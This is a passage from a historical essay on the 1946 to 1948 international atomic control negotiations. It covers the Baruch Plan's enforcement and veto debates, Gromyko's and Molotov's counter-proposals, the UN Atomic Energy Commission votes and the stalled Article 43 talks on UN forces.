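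The plan itself created part of the danger, because a nation could cut the time it needed from several years to 12 months only by seizing plants that the Authority would have built. The 12 months was also the time needed to make a single bomb, whereas the consultants estimated that a stock large enough to influence a war would take a year or more. Baruch presumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb, which makes his deadline look less strict than he claimed. But one bomb might have been enough for a government that had seized a plant to deter others from going to war, because it could destroy the port where they meant to land.

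### Where the warning time goes

Baruch treated debate as the step that would waste the warning time. A rough estimate of how long each of the five steps of enforcement takes can test this. Somebody detects the violation, an official body confirms it, governments decide to act, their forces mobilise, and those forces reach the plant and stop the work.

In the table, only the 12 months (52 weeks) comes from Baruch. He gave no figure for a seizure after secret preparation, so the 26 weeks is an assumption. The other numbers are also assumptions, and describe an open seizure under a treaty with fixed punishments and no veto, so the three early steps are quick. The military figures for a great power are harder to choose. For comparison, the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, and its first big landing across the Atlantic, in French North Africa, came eleven months later,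 when Germany was still far from defeat.

| Step (weeks) | Great power, no preparation | Great power, secret preparation | Small state with no protector | Great power, secret preparation, but a strike force stands ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mobilisation | 26 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| Action | 26 | 26 | 4 | 1 |
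| Total needed | 58 | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Warning time | 52 | 26 | 52 | 26 |
| Time left over | −6 | −32 | 36 | 18 |

Against a great power, mobilisation and action together take 52 weeks, which would use up the warning time even if the Council detected, judged and decided everything immediately. The enforcers would be late after a two-week debate and later still after a twelve-week one. The result for an unprepared great power depends on the assumptions. Halving the two military figures cuts the total to 32 weeks, which leaves 20 weeks for argument within Baruch's 12 months but is still longer than 26 weeks.

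Enforcers would have had so much time to act against a small state that a long debate would have done little harm. A veto would still have ended the process, so Baruch's rule against vetoes would have helped most in these cases. If a permanent member protected the small state but was unwilling to fight for it, the other members could have ordered action in time. If the protector was willing to fight, they would again have faced a great power.

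Baruch's worry about debate fits the last column, where bombers are waiting within range. There, the finding and the decision take five of the eight weeks, and ten more weeks of argument would use up over half of the time left. His case for haste therefore makes most sense if somebody has a strike force ready, but he did not mention one in the speech.

All four columns assume that the seizure is obvious, but a hidden plant could leave far less time. In August 1946 General Groves told Baruch's delegation that some large American factories could easily conceal any of the separation methods used at Oak Ridge, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946). Acheson thought that inspectors who only observed could not tell what was happening until the last stages of production, which moved so fast that discovery would come too late. He was arguing for international operation of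 every stage, from the mine onwards. His point also means that if a secret plant were built even with the Authority operating every stage, the voting rule would hardly matter.

### Who would carry out the punishment

Two months after the speech, the American delegation still did not know who would punish a violator, or with what. On 22 August Baruch and his staff met the American officers on the Military Staff Committee in New York. Hancock told them the delegation's thinking had not "completely jelled" on whether any atomic bombs should exist anywhere in the world. The problem seemed easier if there were none, but then it was unclear how anyone would deal with a violator. Baruch said he wanted the military's help with that question.

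General George Kenney, an air force commander, wanted the United States to keep a stockpile of bombs in trust, available to the Military Staff Committee's force whenever the Security Council called for them. Eberstadt did not think other nations would accept an American stockpile as a contribution to a common force. He thought that if any bombs remained, the United Nations force would have to hold them physically, and that having none at all was closer to the organisation's aims. General Lyman Lemnitzer objected that if no international body had bombs, any nation would have a stronger incentive to get some and use them.

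None of these proposals resolves the conflict between fast reprisal and long warning, which two remarks at the meeting brought out. Admiral Richmond Turner said that speed of reprisal would be especially important in an atomic age, and that reprisal would be quicker and more effective if bombs still existed. Lincoln Gordon, of Baruch's staff, said that warning would be very short while bombs existed and considerably longer if there were none. Both were right, because a force with bombs could strike within days, but so could a government that seized them. On the assumptions in the table, the Council would need six weeks to detect a violation, make a finding and decide what to do. If a country seized the bombs that a United Nations force kept on its territory, the force would have to respond before the Council had finished, or accept that the country was now an atomic power.

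General Charles Cabell raised the idea of dividing the bombs' components among several powers, so that no single nation could use the bombs. The Security Council could call the components in. This deals with theft rather well, but others at the meeting pointed out that a great power could veto the call. Even under a simple majority vote, they said, the Council could not use the weapon instantly, and instant use was the reason for keeping it.

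Eberstadt suggested taking the options in stages, with American trusteeship first, then possession by the United Nations force, and finally destruction. Searls fully agreed. The sequence would have spread the risks over time, as Eberstadt intended. It would also have allowed punishment by atomic attack at first, when the United States would have had its own bombs anyway, but not once the system was complete. The State Department's notes of the meeting contain no proposal for particular bases, and nobody named a commander for the force.

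The officers were also in no hurry to give up the American bombs. Turner pointed out that the United States had not definitely committed to destroying them and had only proposed to dispose of them under the terms of the treaty. He worried that the public thought otherwise. The public had some reason to think so, since Baruch had also said in June that the United States was ready to "proscribe and destroy" the weapon.

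The delegation's attitude to the veto was less consistent still. Hancock expected the treaty to set conditions for disposing of the bombs, and somebody would have to certify that states had met them. Kenney proposed the Military Staff Committee, partly because it reported to the Security Council, where the United States would keep its veto. Eberstadt called this a very good suggestion, even though the delegation wanted to abolish the veto on punishment. A government might reasonably want a veto over disarmament but not over punishment. Still, the Americans plainly understood why a great power would not want to leave its security to a majority vote.

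Baruch had set another condition that was hard to meet. He said in the speech that a country giving up its "winning weapons" also needed a guarantee of safety against biological weapons and gas, and perhaps against war itself. In August, Generals Ridgway, Kenney and Groves all advised against widening the talks to other weapons, and Hancock said there was no known way to control biological warfare effectively. Taken literally, Baruch's condition would have let the United States keep its atomic bombs indefinitely.

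This raises the suspicion that nobody meant the plan to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period for lessons about later technologies, conclude that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Some of the August discussion fits this reading. Groves wanted the world to see that Russia had been given every chance, so that the United States could count on support if Russia refused. Hancock said that the delegation did not intend to compromise the basic principles, although Truman had told reporters on 20 June that "of course there will be negotiation" (Truman Library, 1946).

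Yet the delegation spent an afternoon discussing who should hold the bombs, which it would hardly have done if it were only putting on a show. Eberstadt opposed even considering an alternative plan because he feared that others would see the original as a pretext and suspect the Americans of wanting an atomic alliance against Russia. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the policymaking of these years as closer to "muddling through" than to grand strategy, and that description fits the August meeting better than pure cynicism does, since the delegation was still looking for a way to carry out the punishments it had asked the world to accept.

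### Acheson's objection and Baruch's answer

The State Department had never been comfortable with the emphasis on enforcement. Shortly after the speech, Doyle (1946) told Acheson in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* that the talks should keep strictly to what an international authority would do, and that it was unwise "even to branch out to the enforcement problem now". His objection was about timing, so a negotiator could accept it and still want punishments in the final treaty.

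Acheson had a more basic objection, which he discussed with Ross for three hours on 2 November. He said that no marshal or sheriff could automatically enforce the law against a state, so no sanction was automatic. The possible violator in every American's mind was the Soviet Union, not a small power. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the signatories would split almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength, and the result would be war. The same was true without a treaty, so the punishment clauses added very little. The forces that the Charter envisaged would be no good against a major power. Acheson thought that what mattered was whether governments would act, "treaty or no treaty", and he dismissed the rest as "paper talk".

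Baruch had answered in June that it would be a "deception" to hide from the delegates and their peoples that punishment lay at the heart of the security system. Governments had tried renunciation without guarantees before, he argued, and it had failed, so nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb.

Acheson was just as concerned as Baruch about misleading people, and told Ross that the government should not "kid the American people along". Baruch feared that the public would feel safe because states had promised not to make bombs. Acheson feared that a promise to punish violators would have the same effect. In 1946, neither promise was a good reason to feel safe. The two men disagreed about whether promising punishment in advance would change what governments did after a violation.

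Baruch's position had some merit, because a violator could not count on a deadlocked Council. Governments willing to act would have the law on their side, which might bring in allies or persuade a reluctant legislature. But the promise to punish violators would not make a war any less destructive, and the League of Nations had already tried something similar. Article 16 of its Covenant obliged members to cut off trade at once with any member that went to war in breach of its commitments. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the members imposed some sanctions but left out oil, because the leading powers did not want to push Mussolini into war with them. The obligation was clear and Italy could not veto the sanctions, but governments still weighed the consequences before acting, as Acheson expected governments to do.

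Acheson and Baruch disagreed less than Acheson's language suggests. Acheson accepted that a treaty needed some enforcement system and warned only against relying on it too heavily. Baruch's staff were looking for a way round the dispute. According to Acheson, they hoped to interpret Article 51, the Charter's clause on self-defence, as creating an obligation as well as a right, so that no veto would apply. Acheson did not think this very important. The interpretation would have solved the legal problem if lawyers could treat an illegal plant as an armed attack, but each government would still have decided for itself whether to fight.

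Acheson also doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and said he had definite information that the British disagreed. But on 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the rule against vetoing punishments by ten votes to none, with Britain in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. When Baruch resigned a few days later, Truman called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The vote did not oblige any of the ten governments to supply forces to carry out a punishment.

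## The Soviet counter-plan and the negotiations of 1946 to 1948

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, introduced a different treaty on 19 June 1946 and argued for it during the six months before Baruch won his ten votes. He had little support at the meeting where he introduced it. Smith (1946) reported from Moscow, in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, that even the Soviet press named six governments that had endorsed the American proposals there.

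### A ban within three months

Gromyko presented a three-page text, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), and went through its terms again in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Every state that signed would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and to destroy its whole stock, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. Within six months, each state would also pass laws with severe penalties for violators. Any country could join, whether or not it belonged to the United Nations, according to a press summary in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

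The penal laws, like the trials of individuals that Baruch suggested, could do little about a government that ordered its own scientists to build a bomb. Critics pointed this out, and Gromyko replied on 31 July that they had misread him. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports him as saying that the Security Council should take international action against violators and, if necessary, impose sanctions. Since he also insisted on keeping the veto, a permanent member could have blocked any sanctions against itself.

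The draft provided for no inspectors. Gromyko left control of peaceful atomic energy to a second agreement, and the Department of Energy historians note that he would consider measures to ensure compliance only after the ban was in operation. He defended this sequence at length before the Security Council in 1948, arguing that control made no sense until states had decided what it was for, and that its only possible purpose was to enforce a ban. He answered the objection that a state might break the ban by saying that a state might break any treaty, and that countries could have no normal relations if they refused to sign treaties for that reason.

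Most treaties work without inspectors, but usually because the injured party can see a breach and respond in time. A country would notice within days if a trading partner closed its ports in breach of an agreement, but a secret bomb program might go undetected until the bombs existed. Many countries had also joined the 1925 ban on using poison gas, which had no inspections, and neither side used gas generally on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. But both sides kept large stocks of gas and could have answered an attack in kind, whereas Gromyko's treaty would have abolished stocks of atomic bombs. His argument about purpose was sound, but it didn't explain why the ban had to come into force before the controls.

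### Which side would take the first risk

Under the American proposal, unlike the Soviet one, the United States would dispose of its bombs only once a system of controls, introduced in stages, was working.

| | Soviet order | American order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American bombs | Destroyed within three months | Kept until a late stage |
| International inspectors | Admitted after a second agreement, with no date | Admitted during the transition, with surveys by ground and air |
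| Main risk for the United States | It disarms and cannot see what the Soviet Union is doing | It shares knowledge, and later its plants, with a possible enemy |
| Main risk for the Soviet Union | The United States hides some bombs | It reveals its mines and factories while the United States is still armed |
| Position if the process stops halfway | No declared bombs, but the American plants still run | The American bombs remain, and the Americans know the Soviet sites |

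The risk to the United States of banning atomic weapons before setting up inspection, as the Soviet Union proposed, is easy to exaggerate. If the ban had come into force on 1 January 1947, the United States would have destroyed its bombs by the end of March. If the Soviet Union had secretly continued its program at its actual pace, it would have tested a bomb in August 1949, about 29 months after the American bombs were destroyed. Throughout those months the United States would still have had Oak Ridge, Hanford and the people who ran them, because the draft banned weapons but not plants. It could have made new bombs within months of learning that the Soviet Union was cheating. But it might not have learned in time, because nobody would have had the right to inspect.

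Soviet leaders would also have had to take American compliance on trust. The plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb weighed about six kilograms, and without inspectors the Soviet Union could not have found out whether the Americans had kept a few pieces that size in a vault.

The order of stages in the American plan was harder on the Soviet Union. A survey of Soviet uranium mines and factories would also have given American bombers a list of targets. In its first report, the UN Atomic Energy Commission proposed that it decide by its usual majority when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union could therefore have opened its territory and then waited indefinitely for seven of the twelve members to agree that it was time for the United States to disarm.

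In principle the two governments could have split the risk into small exchanges, such as giving up a tenth of the bombs in return for a survey of one region. The commission recommended an orderly sequence of steps, but in December 1946 it listed the transition among the questions it still had to study. The delegates spent most of the negotiations arguing, without a timetable, about who should go first.

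### Who would declare a violation

Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister and the commission's first chairman, looked for common ground in a small subcommittee in early July. The commission printed the subcommittee's papers with its first report, and they give more detail than Baruch's speech on who would rule that a state had broken the treaty.

In a memorandum of 12 July, the Americans proposed that the Atomic Development Authority should make final decisions on routine administration. A review board might hear appeals on more serious matters, and the Security Council would enforce the board's rulings as procedural questions, not subject to the veto. If the Authority found an offence as serious as those on Baruch's list, it would certify the offence to the Council, the General Assembly and every state in the treaty. The Council would then choose the response without a veto. This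 would have moved the finding of guilt from a political body to a technical one. The Americans argued that some decisions following a certificate would be "essentially procedural".

That argument had a weakness, because the great powers had declared at San Francisco in 1945 that the veto also applied to votes on whether a question was procedural. The Soviet Union could have used one veto to keep the matter from being classed as procedural and another to block action.

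Evatt preferred to keep the Council and the agency apart. He thought the Council's duty was to stop aggression, whatever weapon was used, while the atomic treaty should have its own penalties and an impartial international court. The court could have judged a country that broke the terms of a fuel licence, and the agency could have cut off the fuel, but neither could have ordered an attack on a hidden plant.

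Gromyko told the subcommittee that he could not accept an autonomous control body under any circumstances. He also thought it impractical to divide sanctions between the agency and the Council, and said that a treaty based on the Charter's principles would raise no veto problem. He was probably right about the sanctions that mattered most, since losing a fuel licence was unlikely to stop a government determined to have the bomb. But under the Council's usual voting rules, a permanent member accused of a violation could have vetoed sanctions against itself.

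Later that month Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) dates the speech to 24 July but places it in the Security Council. The commission's records show that its committee on controls, Committee 2, met that day. Two days later he told the committee that his ban was the practical course and that other countries' plans only looked radical, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. On 31 July he said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, because only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

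On the same day, Committee 2 asked its scientists whether effective control was possible. They reported that they had found no scientific reason to think it technically unfeasible, and they declined to discuss whether it was politically feasible. The Soviet scientist voted for the report in September, with the reservation that it rested on limited information and that most of its conclusions were therefore hypothetical.

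### Molotov's offer and Stalin's cables

The Soviet position began to change in the autumn of 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces a set of cables from Stalin's personal files, mostly from the last three months of that year. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, one of Stalin's closest associates, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He wrote that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification.

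Molotov addressed the General Assembly on 29 October. He condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly and called for a general reduction of arms, with a ban on atomic weapons as the most urgent part. The Americans objected that he had offered no international control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent control within the "Security Council system", with special bodies for inspection. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that control of atomic energy be separate from control of other arms, because he expected the first to be permanent and the second temporary.

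The cables show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, down to the wording of resolutions. In early December Stalin accepted an American draft on arms reduction as a basis for agreement and advised Molotov against adding amendments that he expected to fail. Molotov justified the offer of inspection to Stalin by describing the American criticism, which suggests that the offer was at least partly a reply to it.

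The documents do not show whether Stalin would have let inspectors into a Soviet plutonium works. He approved a sentence about inspection bodies without discussing where inspectors could go, whether they could arrive unannounced or what would happen if a local official turned them away. The Wilson Center's introduction notes that the leaders' close attention does not prove they thought an agreement possible or even desirable, and that in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb.

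Two other pieces of evidence count against him. The Department of Energy historians, drawing on an account by Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay, report that the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Lindsay in October 1946 that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside "interference or control". Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. Gromyko's opinion deserves some weight because he had known Stalin. But he added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, which leaves open what Stalin would have done if he had expected the Americans to disarm.

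Molotov's offer did lead to a General Assembly resolution, passed unanimously on 14 December, that called for an international system of control and inspection "within the framework of the Security Council". Special organs would run the system, with powers drawn from the treaties that created them. The resolution also urged the Council to speed up the supply of armed forces under Article 43. Soviet delegates stressed the system's link with the Council, while the Americans could point out that a treaty might give the special organs whatever powers its members chose.

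### The vote of 30 December 1946

By then Baruch had decided to force a vote. On 5 December he gave the commission a set of findings and recommendations for its first report, and Gromyko (1946) forwarded them to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. In the English version of the Russian cable, the permanent members "should agree not to use their right of veto" to protect a violator. The final report went further, stating that once the treaty had defined the crimes and the punishments, there would be "no legal right, by 'veto' or otherwise" to protect a wilful violator from the consequences.

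Under the earlier wording, each great power would have kept its veto but promised not to use it in these cases. The later wording would have removed the right itself, although the Charter that granted it stayed unchanged. In a crisis the difference might have been slight. If the Soviet Union had broken the atomic treaty by making bombs, it could have broken it again by voting against sanctions. The Council would still have counted votes under the Charter, and the motion would have failed. Baruch's rule could therefore bind only a government that meant to keep the treaty. To close this gap, the members would have had to amend the Charter or act outside the Council.

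The drafting committee accepted the rest of the recommendations but sent the passages on the veto to the full commission unresolved. Kihss (1946) covered the final debate for the *New York Herald Tribune* in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Gromyko said that the clause on the veto would undermine the Council and contradict the Charter. He accepted, however, that control and inspection bodies should work by their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Molotov had already agreed that no state should have a veto over their daily work. The dispute over the veto had therefore narrowed to whether it should apply to punishment, although the two sides still disagreed about the order of steps and who would run the plants.

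The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have shown how much of the rest the Soviet Union could support, but he didn't press the idea. Baruch won his ten votes at 3:27 p.m. on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy historians date the vote to 31 December, but that is the date on the report and the commission's deadline for delivering it to the Council. Kihss's date of 30 December is safer because he also gives the hour of the vote.

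The ten governments had approved a milder scheme than the one from Lilienthal's board. The commission found that inspectors with unrestricted access could watch over mines adequately, so the agency did not have to own them. The commission was much stricter about separation plants. Operators could not measure the uranium going in and coming out accurately enough to prove that none was missing, so the commission concluded that the agency had to appoint the managers. It reached the same conclusion about the plants that extracted plutonium. These findings became the core of the majority plan, the control scheme that most members of the commission supported until the talks ended.

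The report covered punishment in much less detail. The commission wanted a "swift and certain" procedure for establishing violations, with the agency reporting serious ones at once to the treaty's members, the Assembly and the Security Council, but it did not specify a court, penalties or deadlines. It had considered the seizure of plants only in a preliminary way, and it called the main questions about seizure political rather than technical.

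### The Article 51 clause

The commission noted in a short paragraph of its report that a violation might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, which offered states a way to act without the Council's approval. Evatt had written almost the same sentence in July. The paragraph is not in the text of 5 December that Gromyko cabled to Moscow, so somebody added it during the following weeks. The drafting committee recorded no disagreement about it, but the Soviet delegate was taking no part in the discussion by then.

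Because Article 51 allows self-defense only against an armed attack, the Americans' July memorandum had proposed that the treaty redefine the term to include some of the steps that come before dropping a bomb. The commission left out that definition and did not say which violations were grave enough to justify self-defense, who would decide, or how much force a state could use in response.

The clause might have come into use if the agency had reported a hidden separation plant in the Urals and the Soviet Union had vetoed sanctions in spite of its promise. American and British bombers could then have destroyed the plant, and the two governments could have notified the Council that they had acted in self-defence. The Soviet Union could have replied that there had been no attack before the bombing. Under Article 51 the right to self-defence lasts until the Council takes the necessary measures,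 but the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto any measure against itself. The Council would therefore have been unable to order the attack beforehand or to condemn it afterwards.

The clause would therefore have returned enforcement largely to individual states, at least in cases that involved a great power. Each government would still have decided for itself whether to fight, as Acheson expected in any case. The agency would have supplied the evidence, and a finding by international inspectors might have persuaded a hesitant ally.

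The clause arguably created no new right, because a commission's report could not change the Charter or what "armed attack" had meant in 1945. But it gave any member that wanted to use force an argument for doing so. If the United States had been slow to destroy its bombs, the Soviet Union could have called the delay a grave violation. A small country next to a violator could have claimed the same right, but would have had no bombers with which to act on it.

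### Inspection without ownership

The Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. On 11 June Gromyko proposed the inspection system that Molotov had promised. States would keep their own mines and plants. An international control commission, attached to the Security Council, would visit them periodically, check their accounts and stocks, and carry out special investigations when it suspected a violation. It could make recommendations to governments and recommend measures against a violator to the Security Council. The Council would decide whether to act, and its permanent members would keep their veto.

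A later US government summary, in a collection of nuclear documents kept by the advocacy group ICAAD, treats the proposals of June 1946 as essentially the Soviet position for years afterwards. That is fair on the veto but a little harsh on inspection. In 1946 Gromyko had left inspection for later, and he now described it in some detail. He had also partly answered the question of who would find a violation by proposing an international body that would investigate and report, but its conclusions would not be binding.

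The majority had good technical grounds for finding the Soviet inspection proposal inadequate. If the managers of a separation plant could not tell from their own accounts whether a little uranium was missing, inspectors who came a few times a year would do no better. Inspectors who normally saw only declared plants would also have trouble collecting the evidence to justify a special investigation elsewhere.

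The Soviet scheme looks less strange now than it did to the majority. Like the body the Soviets proposed, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects plants that states own and reports violations to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. Its record supports both sides of the 1947 argument. Many governments that would never have handed over their plants have accepted its inspections. But its inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s and missed a large secret weapons program, which came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

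The commission's second report, in September 1947, moved further from the Soviet position. The agency would now own uranium and thorium as soon as they were mined, and would own and run all the dangerous plants. The report described the agency's powers of survey and inspection in detail but did not develop the rules on punishment. This time the Soviet Union voted against the report, and only Poland abstained.

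### The votes of 1948 and the quarrel over quotas

In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted that it was deadlocked and recommended suspending its work. When the Security Council debated this in June, Gromyko accused the Americans of burying the ban under lesser questions. He described the Baruch Plan as an international trust that American monopolies would run as they liked. In the next debate, according to the Council's record, Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, attacked the proposal to suspend the talks.

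On 22 June nine members of the Council voted to approve the majority plan. The Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it, and the Soviet vote was a veto. The veto had little practical effect, because the commission had recommended that the system start only when the states necessary for its success had ratified the treaty, and the Soviet Union was plainly one of them.

The Council passed the reports to the General Assembly, where no state had a veto. On 4 November the Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and asked the commission to resume its work. The Assembly could recommend the plan to governments but not impose it.

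That autumn the Soviet government partly dropped its demand that a ban come before controls. Andrei Vyshinsky, who led its delegation to the Assembly, proposed that both take effect simultaneously. This met the objection that Gromyko's original plan had no controls in place while the Americans disarmed. The Americans would still have faced a risk, because an agency would need years to recruit inspectors and survey a country the size of the Soviet Union, while the United States could dismantle its bombs in weeks. The Soviet idea of control was also still periodic inspection of national plants, which the majority had already rejected.

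The two sides also disagreed about production quotas. Under the majority plan, the treaty would have set how much atomic fuel could be produced and held in each country's territory, to keep the strategic balance that Lilienthal's board had wanted. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, includes a November 1948 draft directive for the Soviet delegation. The directive contrasts the British and American view with the Soviet position that quotas were useless unless states also prohibited atomic weapons.

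The Soviet objection was partly valid for the transition period. If the United States had kept fifty bombs while every great power received the same quota of new fuel, it would still have been fifty bombs ahead. The majority could reply that its treaty included a ban, which would take effect once the controls were working. But nobody had agreed on a date for the ban, and a quota would have limited Soviet production from the day it came into force.

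## Article 43: the forces the Security Council never received

The atomic negotiators argued for two years over whether a permanent member could veto its own punishment. Even if they had settled the question, the Security Council would have had no troops to send. During the talks, the Military Staff Committee tried to write the rules for the Article 43 agreements, but the five military staffs fully agreed on only 25 of 41 draft rules.

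### Seven articles of the Charter

Articles 42 to 47 and Article 106 form a single mechanism. Article 42 lets the Council use air, sea or land forces for a show of strength, a blockade or a larger operation.

Article 43 was supposed to provide the Security Council's forces. Under it, every member of the United Nations promises to make troops, assistance and facilities available to the Council "on its call and in accordance with a special agreement or agreements" (quoted in the United Nations' *Article 43*, an official guide to the article's use). The agreements would set how many troops of each type a state would provide, how ready they would be and roughly where they would be stationed. Each state would then ratify its agreement as its own constitution required.

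Under this wording, France, for instance, undertook in 1945 to supply forces, but it had no specific obligation to the Council until it had ratified an agreement. Negotiations were to take place "as soon as possible", with no deadline for finishing them. Without agreements, the Council could ask for soldiers but could not require any government to send them.

Articles 44 to 47 cover the use of the forces. Article 44 lets a state outside the Council take part in decisions about its own contingent, so that it need not send troops into an operation on which it had no vote. Article 45 requires members to hold air contingents "immediately available" for urgent action. Article 46 gives the planning to the Council, with help from the Military Staff Committee, which Article 47 makes responsible for the "strategic direction" of the forces. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, calls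 the committee a prime example of an under-used part of the Charter.

Article 106 was a stopgap. The five permanent members would consult one another about joint action on behalf of the United Nations until the Council had enough forces to begin its work under Article 42. All five had to agree to any joint action, so the article could not be used against any of them.

### Why the forces would be national

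The choice of national contingents dates from the autumn of 1944, when American, British, Soviet and Chinese delegations drafted an outline of the new organisation at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. The Soviet delegation proposed an international air force corps but gave way to the Americans and the British, who wanted to rely on national units. The idea survived only in the air contingents of Article 45.

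The Soviet proposal for an "air force corps" is weak evidence that Stalin's government was once ready to give the United Nations an armed force of its own. The name does not make clear whether the organisation would have recruited and paid the crews, making the corps a standing force, or whether governments would have pooled their squadrons. At the same conference the Soviet delegation insisted on a veto without exceptions, so the corps could not have been used against Soviet wishes.

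By 1947 the American government treated national contingents as a matter of principle. Herschel Johnson, its deputy representative, told the Council on 4 June that the United Nations was not a world government and rested on the sovereign equality of its members, so it "could not have a permanent standing armed force of its own" in the sense that nations did (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Meeting*, 1947). This does not quite follow, because the American atomic plan would have given an agency of equally sovereign states its own engineers and geologists, and possibly guards. An international army differed from such a staff because a government might one day have to fight it.

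Johnson also contrasted the Charter with the League of Nations, which had relied on each member to carry out sanctions by itself. Under the Charter, governments would commit their forces in advance, and he said that nobody had ever attempted anything like it.

The UN Participation Act of December 1945 allowed the US president to negotiate an Article 43 agreement, but Congress had to approve it before it took effect. After that, he could supply the forces listed in the agreement whenever the Council called for them, without returning to Congress. The Act gave him no authority to send more. In 1949 Congress also allowed him to lend the United Nations up to 1,000 people for noncombat duties.

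Congress was therefore prepared to give up its vote on each operation in return for a vote on the total size of the American contingent. This was a considerable concession from a legislature with the constitutional power to declare war. It also made the contingent's size the main question for Congress to decide.

### What the five staffs agreed

On 16 February 1946, less than two weeks after the Military Staff Committee first met, the Council told it to study Article 43 as its first task. By February 1947 the committee had still sent no recommendations. That month, after the General Assembly had appealed for faster progress, the Council gave the committee until 30 April to propose basic principles.

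The committee met the deadline with a draft of 41 articles. The five delegations accepted 25 of them outright and disagreed on 14. The Soviet delegation accepted the other two, which concerned the total size of the force, only if the permanent members made equal contributions. The Soviet Union opposed the other four delegations on nine of the 14 disputed articles. The remaining disputes split the delegations differently. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union both rejected a French and Chinese text on national emergencies, while France sided with the Soviet Union on supply.

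Under the agreed articles, states would draw the force from the best trained and equipped units they normally maintained. The permanent members would supply most of it at first. A state that could not send troops could offer facilities or other help. The articles ruled out urging any state to enlarge its armed forces for the purpose, so the contingents would come from forces that already had other duties.

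National governments would exclusively command these units until the Council called for them. Only the Council could decide to use them, and it could use them only for as long as the task required. They would then come under its "control", which the committee translated into French as *autorité* and into Russian as the word for subordination. The Military Staff Committee would direct their strategy. Even then, each government would appoint its own contingent's commander, who could communicate directly with it "on all matters", and the men would remain under their own country's discipline.

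The Security Council would have controlled such a force only as long as each contributing government cooperated. If a British general thought an order would waste his men, he could have telephoned London, and the cabinet, if it agreed, could have told him not to move. Britain would have broken its agreement, but the Council could not have made his division advance.

The same was broadly true of the Allied armies in the Second World War, and they had won. Johnson drew on that experience when he told the Council that combining national forces was practical and had made the Allied forces far more effective. But the wartime governments had a common enemy, while the agreed articles had to work for governments that increasingly suspected each other.

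### Equal or "comparable" contributions

A dispute over what each permanent member should contribute stopped the Council. The Soviet text required contributions to be equal in overall strength and composition, although the Council could make an exception if a permanent member asked for one. The other four powers wanted "comparable" overall contributions, which could differ widely in their land, sea and air components.

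Johnson argued for a mobile force that could strike quickly at long range. He said that long-range aircraft, carriers and amphibious landings had beaten Japan, and that the United Nations had no Maginot Line to defend. He thought the states that had such forces should supply most of them, and the others could make up the difference with other troops or with facilities.

Gromyko answered on 6 June. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (1947) records his argument that the five powers had equal responsibility under the Charter and should therefore have an equal position in the force. He warned that if one power supplied most of the aircraft and another most of the ships, some would predominate and might use the force in their own interests. He thought even the weaker powers could manage equal shares, because the Council needed only a relatively small force now that Germany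 and Japan were beaten.

Strict equality would have limited each part of the force to what the weakest permanent member could provide. China had no aircraft carriers, so no permanent member could have contributed any. The French delegation called the demand for contributions equal in quantity and quality "Utopian", and the Belgian delegate, Fernand van Langenhove, was inclined to agree. Gromyko's exceptions could have helped, but they required a decision by the Council, so the Soviet Union could have blocked an American request to provide more bombers than the others.

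Gromyko feared American predominance even though the Council could not use the force without Soviet consent. He may not have thought the veto entirely secure, since ten governments had voted only five months earlier to remove it for the punishment of atomic violations. If that idea had spread, a largely American strike force would have been much more alarming to the Soviet Union, though Gromyko did not make this argument in his speech.

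### Bases, garrisons and the journey home

The Americans, British and Chinese wanted each Article 43 agreement to include a general guarantee of passage and the use of available bases. The French wording differed, but it also provided for bases. Johnson explained that the huge forces his country had mobilised could not have struck the enemy without bases nearby. The US Navy had developed floating bases in the Pacific, where suitable land bases were lacking.

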